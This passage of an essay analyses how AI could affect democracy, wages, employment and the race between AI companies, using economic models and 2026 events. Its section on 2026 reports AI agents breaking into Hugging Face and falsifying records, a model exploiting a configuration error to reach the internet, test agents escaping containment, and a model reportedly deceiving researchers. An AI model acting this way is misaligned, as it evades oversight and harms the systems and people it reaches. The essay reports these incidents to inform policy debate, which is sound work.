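States funded by oil offer a closer test of what happens when a government doesn't need its citizens' taxes. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", whose revenue comes largely from foreign payments for their resources. Their rulers can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite without having to bargain with taxpayers.

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that those that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. He found some evidence that low taxes and generous spending were a cause, and some that spending on repression was too. But such comparisons can mislead. Saudi Arabia, for example, differs from Denmark in many ways besides its oil, and it wasn't a democracy before the oil was discovered.

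Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) therefore followed individual countries over time, with data reaching back to 1800. They asked whether relying more on oil and minerals made a country less democratic than it would otherwise have been. They generally found no such effect, and some results suggested that resources helped democracy. This is the strongest statistical evidence against the "resource curse", as economists call the harm that resource wealth is supposed to do.

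Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross (2014) reanalysed these data and found that the effect of oil had changed over time. Before the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit. Many governments then took over their oil industries, and from about 1980 oil wealth was associated with less democracy. If they are right, the effect depends on whether the money reaches the ruler. Income from AI would then be most dangerous to citizens where a government collects it directly and nobody else can monitor or block the spending.

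Even so, there is much more evidence that oil helps dictatorships last than that it turns established democracies into dictatorships. Norway was a democracy long before it began producing oil in 1971, and it has remained one. Democracies that came to depend on AI profits would start from a position more like Norway's than Saudi Arabia's.

But every oil state has still needed people. Norway still taxes its citizens' wages, and even the richest oil monarchy needs human soldiers, police and officials, any of whom may refuse an order. AI could remove the need for these people as well as for taxes. No country has been in that position, so we don't know how long a democracy would survive in it.

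## Does competition leave work for humans?

American farms had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million in 1960, after tractors, lorries and cars had taken over most of their work. In the early 1980s the economist Wassily Leontief suggested that machines might replace human workers in the same way.

Horses could still pull a plough in 1960, but they cost too much to feed. Suppose keeping a horse costs $1 a day, and tractors lower the value of its daily work from $2 to 60 cents. The horse is still useful, but its owner loses 40 cents a day. Feed also took up roughly a quarter of American cropland before tractors arrived, and farmers could use that land for something they could sell.

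Unlike people, the horses that tractors replaced couldn't own the machines and collect the profits, weren't customers of the farms, and couldn't vote for a tax on tractors. But these differences don't raise the market value of an hour of human work. Someone with no property, no state support and no skill that a machine can't supply more cheaply would be in much the same position as the horse.

### Comparative advantage and the wage cap

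Economists often answer this worry with comparative advantage, a principle that David Ricardo set out in 1817. It implies that even someone who is worse at everything can gain from trade. For example, suppose an AI agent and a person can do either of two tasks:

| Output per hour | Contracts checked | Sales calls made |
|---|---|---|
| AI agent | 20 | 4 |
| Person | 1 | 1 |

The agent gives up checking five contracts for every call it makes, and the person gives up only one. If the person makes a call instead of checking a contract, the agent can make one fewer call and check five more contracts. Together they make as many calls as before and check four more contracts, so it's worth giving the person a job.

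This example takes the number of agents as fixed. Suppose instead that anyone can rent as many agents as they like for $8 an hour. An agent then makes a call for $2 and checks a contract for 40 cents. The person still earns more by making calls than by checking contracts, as Ricardo's principle implies, but customers have no reason to pay more than about $2 for an hour of the person's calls. If AI can do a person's work and suppliers can expand computing, competition caps the wage near the cost of the computing that the work requires.

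The cap would be higher if computing were scarce. If the chips needed for that hour of work could earn $50 in drug research, their owner wouldn't use them to replace a person for $2. But such high earnings would give manufacturers a reason to make more chips.

Comparative advantage guarantees that there is a best use for a person's time, but not that this work pays enough to live on. That depends on what the wage will buy. Someone who earns $20 an hour and spends $400 a week on food and rent has to work 20 hours to pay for them. At $2 an hour, the same person has to work only 10 hours if AI brings the cost down to $20, but 100 hours if scarce land keeps it from falling below $200.

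### Restrepo's model

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo 2025) extends this reasoning to a whole economy. Pascual Restrepo is a Yale economist who sits on an advisory council of the AI company Anthropic. He assumes that AI can do every kind of valuable work, including physical work, with a finite amount of computing, that the supply of computing grows without limit, and that markets are competitive. He calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, which may be true of energy production. He calls other work supplementary, and suggests crafts and hospitality as examples.

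In the model, AI eventually does all kinds of bottleneck work. If AI did only some kinds and people did the rest, AI's output would keep growing while people's stayed fixed, and the economy would gain by moving some computing to the work people do. Restrepo points out that this doesn't contradict Ricardo. A large enough trading partner produces both goods and sets their relative prices, as the rented agents do in the example above.

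If all work is a bottleneck and all workers are alike, total output *Y* is eventually

*Y* = *A*(*Q* + *cH*)

where *Q* is the amount of computing, *H* is the number of workers, *c* is the computing needed to replace one worker, and *A* is the output from one unit of computing. A worker adds as much as *c* units of computing would, and so earns *A* × *c*. Labour's share of income is *cH*/(*Q* + *cH*). With 100 workers, and with *A* and *c* both equal to 1, more computing has this effect:

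| Computing | Output | Wage per worker | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 1 | 50% |
| 900 | 1,000 | 1 | 10% |
| 9,900 | 10,000 | 1 | 1% |

Wages in this economy stop growing, but they don't fall. Supplementary work can remain entirely human, but its wages are below the cost of the computing needed to automate it, since otherwise firms would automate it.

Labour's share might take a long time to become small. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^21 operations per second for all the world's computers and 10^16 to 10^18 for one human brain. If replacing a person took as much computing as a brain performs, the world's computing would have to double about 16 to 23 times to match eight billion people. It would take fewer doublings if AI could do the same work with less computing.

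Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AI, because they could set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. If that were worth more than their work in the AI economy, then in a competitive market they would already be doing it.

But people in such a zone would need land and energy, which AI businesses also want. Restrepo accepts that the argument about wages no longer holds in that case, although he says that wages and income from land together would still rise. That total could rise even if people who own no land became poorer.

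Total wages also don't show losses to particular workers. If a shortage of computing power is delaying automation, the change is gradual and total wages rise throughout. If computing power is plentiful and developers are waiting for better algorithms, a worker's pay can drop suddenly when AI masters the last task that only people with the worker's skill could do.

### The race between automation and capital

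Restrepo assumes that AI can eventually do everything. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, compare that possibility with one in which some tasks always remain too complex. If there is no upper limit to the complexity of human tasks, and enough of them are very complex, people always have enough work and wages may rise forever. If there is a limit and AI reaches it, wages collapse. People keep their share of income in the first case, at least initially, and lose it in the second, as lydianottingham explains in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*

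Wages can also fall before full automation. Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation, which leaves fewer tasks for people, and the accumulation of capital, which makes the remaining tasks more valuable. A simpler model than theirs shows how this works. Suppose buyers always divide their spending equally among all tasks, and the number of workers stays the same:

| Tasks automated | Machines | Output | Wage | Labour's share |
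|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 50% |
| 80% | 4.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 20% |
| 80% | 9.5 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 20% |
| 80% | 16.0 | 15.2 | 3.0 | 20% |

When automation spreads from 50% to 80% of tasks, output rises by a quarter, but workers are left with only a fifth of the tasks and their wage halves. The wage returns to its original level only when there are about 2.4 times as many machines. With still more machines, workers earn more than they did at the start, even though their share of income is much smaller.

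Wages could collapse even if Restrepo is right that workers end up better off than before, because he compares the final wage with wages in an economy that has no computing at all. Wages could climb far above that level while people are the scarcest input, then fall back when they no longer are.

### Work that AI might not take

The wage cap doesn't apply to work that AI can't do at any price. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) supposes that machines can't do one essential physical task. Its main theorem is that labour then keeps a fixed share of income, however much computing there is. If buyers spend 30% of their income on that task, workers receive 30% of a growing total. The result assumes that buyers spend the same fraction of their income on the task whatever happens to prices. It also assumes that robots never learn the task, which isn't guaranteed.

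Checking AI's work might be another bottleneck. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of human verification will limit growth, because unverified AI labour can produce things that only seem valuable. The market experiment in which accuracy fell to 10% shows how this could happen. But human checkers keep their jobs only if AI can't check well enough and somebody pays for the mistakes AI misses.

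Some work is valuable because a person does it. Americans still keep roughly seven million horses, mostly for recreation and sport, and chess fans still watch grandmasters whom any good program could beat. If the owners of computing spent 10% of their income on services that only people could provide, wages for those services would grow as fast as the owners' income. Restrepo doubts that the preference for people is that strong, and asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if an AI as good as the best in the world were available at any hour. He is probably right where people mainly want a result, such as a cure. They are more likely to want a person in a play or a football match, but a few performers can entertain millions.

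Some customers already want work done by humans. In a survey of small American businesses reported in PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring*, 23% said they had gained customers who specifically wanted a person to do the work, and 14% earned money by fixing what AI had produced. But frequent users of AI estimated that they lost 7% of their revenue because customers used AI instead of them. The survey doesn't show how much more customers would pay for a person to do the work.

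A law can also remove the cap, for as long as it stays in force, by requiring a human judge, doctor or pilot. The wage then depends on how many people qualify. If a million people compete for 100,000 protected jobs, they may bid the pay down.

### Living on capital

People could also live on what they own. Restrepo expects most income in the economy he models to go to the owners of computing. Those owners could be ordinary people, though at present they mostly aren't. The richest 10% of American households own about 90% of the stock held by households.

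Competition between firms doesn't by itself take shares away from people. If one company drives another out of business, someone who owns a little of both loses on one and gains on the other. But owners who spend their income fall behind those who reinvest it. Suppose human shareholders and a fund run by AI start with equal wealth and earn 5% a year. The humans spend three fifths of their return, and the fund spends nothing. After 50 years the humans are 2.7 times as rich as they were, but their share of the combined wealth has fallen from 50% to 19%.

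The humans in this example could still live comfortably, but that depends on the price of things that growth can't supply, such as land, because the fund could outbid them. It also depends on whether the law allows a fund to exist without human owners. Ownership could therefore survive competition, but only while courts still enforce it.

Sharing the income would cost the owners little if the economy grew as much as it does in these models. In the last row of the table for Restrepo's model, a 1% tax on income from computing would almost double what each worker has to live on. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) similarly proposes giving workers a small part of AI's rapidly growing output. Restrepo suggests either paying a universal income or treating computing as a public resource, like land, and distributing what it earns.

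### What the job figures show so far

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the most detailed American evidence. It uses payroll records for between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month and finds no widespread loss of jobs. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment in the sample rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

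Workers aged 22 to 25 have fared worse. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the others. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and base pay barely changed. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising where they use it mainly to assist their own work.

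Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused this. Exposed occupations had boomed during the pandemic, and part of the later decline only reversed that boom. When the researchers accounted for the share of workers with degrees in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations shrank from 18 points to 9. That could mean that something else hurt educated workers, or that AI replaces what people learn at university. In a national survey covering 2022 to 2024, the gap was about 2 points, compared with 13 in the payroll data.

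Fairlie and Wu's *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (September 2026) found no spike in unemployment among that summer's new graduates compared with earlier summers, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. The rate was almost two percentage points higher when it included graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one, but this broader rate showed no significant increase either.

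Both findings can be true. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a café counts as employed, but not in the exposed occupation. In the payroll data, growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the losses, and total employment at ages 22 to 25 fell by only about 2%.

Remote work is the main rival explanation. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), Harvard economist David Deming says that junior hiring began to decline about six months before ChatGPT appeared, and he suspects remote work instead. It can make junior staff more expensive to train, according to research cited in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026). Fairlie and Wu also found some link between unemployment in 2026 and jobs that people can do remotely. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the gap even in occupations that can't be done from home, and it kept widening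 until June 2026. Remote work may have started the decline and AI prolonged it, but these data can't separate their effects.

The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* points out that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI. This is evidence against AI being the main cause of the weak job market for young workers, but AI could still have made it worse for some of them.

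AI was also rare in firms when the decline began. In September 2023, 3.7% of firms in the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey reported using it, according to Employ America. In November 2025, Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* put the figure at 11%, weighted by the number of people each firm employs. The Census Bureau changed its question that month, so later figures aren't comparable.

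In a survey of executives at about 6,000 firms in four countries, described in @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), more than 90% said that AI had not changed employment at their firms between 2023 and 2025. The executives expected it to reduce employment by 0.7% over the next three years. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) argues that job losses show up before job creation, and new firms, where many of the new jobs might be, are scarce in the payroll data.

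None of these figures yet tests the long-run claim, because they come from an economy in which AI still can't do most jobs from start to finish. The wage cap would not apply to most workers in that economy even if the theory were correct. Restrepo expects people to keep working, so steady employment doesn't refute the theory, and fewer jobs for young programmers wouldn't confirm that wages eventually stop growing. A better test would follow occupations where AI can do all of the work as well as people can, and compare the pay of the people still doing it with the cost of the computing that could replace them. If pay stayed well above that cost for many years, and neither a law nor a preference for human workers explained the gap, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

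## Can competitors hold back?

Competition can push wages down or spread careless AI only while competitors keep competing. If AI companies slowed down, people would have more time to decide which systems should spread. Two mathematical models describe when companies are likely to cut corners on safety instead of slowing down, and several attempts at restraint in 2026 offer some evidence about how real companies behave.

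### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winning team's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

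A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose none of the *n* teams knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level *s* by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the team also runs an extra risk in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The two effects balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or at full safety if *μ*/(*en*) is more than 1. Adding rivals lowers safety because a team's caution matters only if it wins, and each team is less likely to win.

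With *μ* = 2, the chance of disaster is:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Information raises the risk because a team that knows it is weak can win only by cutting safety, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. But adding rivals sometimes lowers the risk. If capability matters much more than risk-taking (*μ* = 10, *e* = 1) and teams know only their own capability, the risk falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five. Only weak teams cut safety in that case, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

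AI companies publish their systems' test scores, which puts them closest to the last column. But the danger in the model comes from rivals knowing each other's capabilities, so an inspector who told them only whether each company was keeping its safety promises would not add to it.

### When unsafe development spreads

Real companies also earn money during the race and imitate successful rivals, and *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models both. In each round of development, two companies share a small market, and the first to finish all the rounds wins a large prize. A safe company pays for precautions. An unsafe one works faster, but it loses a round's earnings whenever inspectors catch it, and it may suffer a disaster that wipes out everything it has won. Companies copy whichever strategy earns more.

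One of their examples has 100 rounds, a prize of 10,000 and a market worth 4 a round. Precautions cost 1 a round, unsafe companies work 1.5 times as fast, and inspectors catch them half the time. A company's average payoff per round is then:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 51.0 | 1.8 |
| Unsafe, 20% risk of disaster | 121.0 | 61.2 |
| Unsafe, 60% risk | 60.5 | 30.6 |
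| Unsafe, 90% risk | 15.1 | 7.7 |

For example, two safe companies each expect 50 per round from their half of the prize, plus 1 from the market. An unsafe company with a safe rival would average 151.2 per round, but at a 60% risk it keeps this only 40% of the time.

At a 60% risk, each company does better by developing unsafely, whatever its rival does, although both would do better if both were safe. With these numbers, unsafe development spreads against the companies' common interest when the risk is between about 33% and 78%, and regulation helps in that range. Above it, safety spreads by itself, so regulation adds little. Below it, two unsafe companies do better than two safe ones, and Han and colleagues conclude that enforcing safety would reduce welfare.

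That last conclusion is based only on the companies' payoffs. At a 20% risk, each company gains 10.2 per round if both are unsafe. If a disaster also harmed the public by more than 51 on the same scale, the expected harm would exceed that gain.

Regulation helps in a wider range of cases when more companies compete, because a larger group is more likely to include a careless company that wins. Inspection alone doesn't solve the problem in a short race. At a 60% risk, an unsafe company with a safe rival would still average 60 even if inspectors caught it in every round, because it would lose only its market earnings. A regulator would have to threaten the prize, for example by blocking a release.

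In a very long race, the prize for winning matters less than the earnings along the way. Safe development then spreads more easily, and Han and colleagues find cases where regulators should encourage more risk-taking. It therefore matters how close companies think they are to a decisive lead.

### The record of 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that these companies believe they may soon automate AI research, and that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of AI development.

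Some events that year fit this account. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the US administration repeatedly rejected calls for sweeping legislation and that President Trump instead praised "tremendous self-policing".

But companies also held back. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. It announced the pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and said its largest planned training run was still on hold. Its stricter security had brought "great cost and delays", and monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing as the models being monitored. Anthropic also paused some of its training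 environments in August.

OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. It resumed on 1 October, 11 days later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it tested its defences with teams of agents, some of which escaped and reached the internet, and repaired the weaknesses they found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses in an earlier review. OpenAI told them it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

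In late September OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The model had reportedly tried to deceive researchers during tests (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*), and OpenAI said it was not good enough at staying within its authorisation. About seven weeks later, on 17 November, the company released GPT-6.2 Astra (Bloomberg, 2026, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*). According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), it is the company's first public model rated "high" for its ability to speed up AI development. OpenAI had dropped one disobedient variant, as a breeder would, but its line of models kept advancing.

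Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, limits agreed between companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at global coordination. Anthropic committed only to the first. In *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, Cheng (2026) called it a rare moment of agreement among the major companies, but noted that other forces were still pushing for speed.

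On 30 November, Amodei followed this with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic has delayed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, from November to January. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 further employees to safety and related work. The company will test a rule that bars it from using a new leading model to make later ones more capable for 14 days after the new model's training ends. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could surpass humans, hours after the essay appeared.

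Outsiders can't easily check the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and that the company released new models on 9 November, ten days before it went public. It still argues that something was delayed, because Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in its prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

It is too early to judge the White House accord that six companies signed on 29 September. They promised internal controls, a team to check them, outside auditors and review by a committee of each company's board, but the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. On 3 December they agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The terms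 concern safety checks, so a company could meet them and still develop AI as fast as it can.

### How much restraint this was

These episodes show that companies can hold back despite competition. The longest example may be Mythos, a model that Amodei says Anthropic held back from February to June, probably giving up much of a several-month lead. Investors don't seem to have punished the later delay. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning it made headlines, although Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day.

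OpenAI's pauses are limited evidence that competitors can hold back, because stopping may simply have been in its own interest. A company whose agents break into other businesses risks lawsuits and investigations, and in Han and colleagues' example, stopping is the self-interested choice when the risk is 90%. Anthropic's delay is a better test, because Amodei says no incident prompted it. But the delay was partly meant to protect the model's weights from theft, which also benefits Anthropic.

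There is no evidence yet that companies will keep holding back when it becomes expensive. The leading model has changed about every seven weeks, by Epoch AI's count, so a company that delays by six weeks may lose little more than one turn in the lead. Holding back for a year while a rival took its customers would be a harder test.

Trying to lead by example can also speed up the race. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Anthropic has to stay near the front to influence its rivals, and that staying there pushes them to go faster too.

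### Rules that would change selection

Amodei now wants a law that would make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. It would also let authorities block training or release if a model posed unacceptable risks.

Han and colleagues' model suggests why such a law might help. Suppose a waiting period cut the speed advantage of unsafe companies from 50% to 10%. At a 60% risk, an unsafe company with a safe rival would then average about 44, less than the 51 it would get by being safe, so no company would gain by being the first to break the rule. But a safe company with an unsafe rival would still get only about 2, so everyone would have to start together, which is hard to arrange without a law.

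A US law wouldn't bind Chinese companies. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that making AI safe requires slowing down for many years, far longer than the US lead over China, and so probably requires an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate such an agreement. Dario Amodei considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland is right that a US law can't give researchers more time than the lead allows, but even a few months would help if they used that time well.

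Müller and colleagues, who are evolutionary biologists, want to regulate reproduction more directly, by letting AI systems reproduce only under complete, centralised human control. This would remove the conditions for blind selection, but people have already downloaded millions of copies of published models, and no government can recall them all. Centralised control would also give whoever held it enormous power over everyone who uses AI.

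Rana and Singh propose more limited rules. Developers of high-impact agents would keep lineage records of their prompts, memories, tools, fine-tuned components and merged models. They could not release agents that acquire cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision. Every variant would carry a signature that its developer could revoke, and would have to pass shutdown tests set in advance.

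Such records would help investigators trace a dangerous trait to its source and find that source's other descendants. But they would work best for companies that already cooperate. On Hugging Face, uploaders can leave out a model's parent, and the agents that broke into the site falsified parts of their records. An agent that flatters its users could also pass all of these thresholds. The rules could reduce the risk of runaway copying while barely affecting market selection.

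Hendrycks places some hope in institutions that encourage competitors to cooperate. These could address the race itself, but companies that agree to limit progress may look like a cartel. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US competition law, has warned companies against using safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep rivals out. An agreement would therefore need a public authority that can approve it and punish any company that exceeds its limits, including those that never joined.

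### Precaution on both sides

How far such rules should go depends partly on whether one accepts the precautionary principle, which Müller and colleagues invoke. Boudry rejects it because precautions have downsides of their own, and the debate over pausing AI illustrates his point.

Pausing could reduce the risk of losing control, but it could also let an authoritarian state take the lead. Aiming to avoid the worst outcome isn't enough to decide whether to pause without some estimate of how likely each outcome is.

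Müller and colleagues reply, in effect, that nobody can make such estimates confidently, because AI companies disclose too little and AI progress may speed itself up. Even without good estimates, it helps to ask which mistakes people could correct.

An unnecessary six-week delay would postpone some benefits by six weeks, but an agent that copies itself and evolves may be impossible to get back once someone releases it. Precaution is therefore a good argument for short delays and for the ban on releasing self-replicating agents that both sides support. It is a weaker argument for a pause of many years, during which people would die of diseases that AI might have helped to cure.
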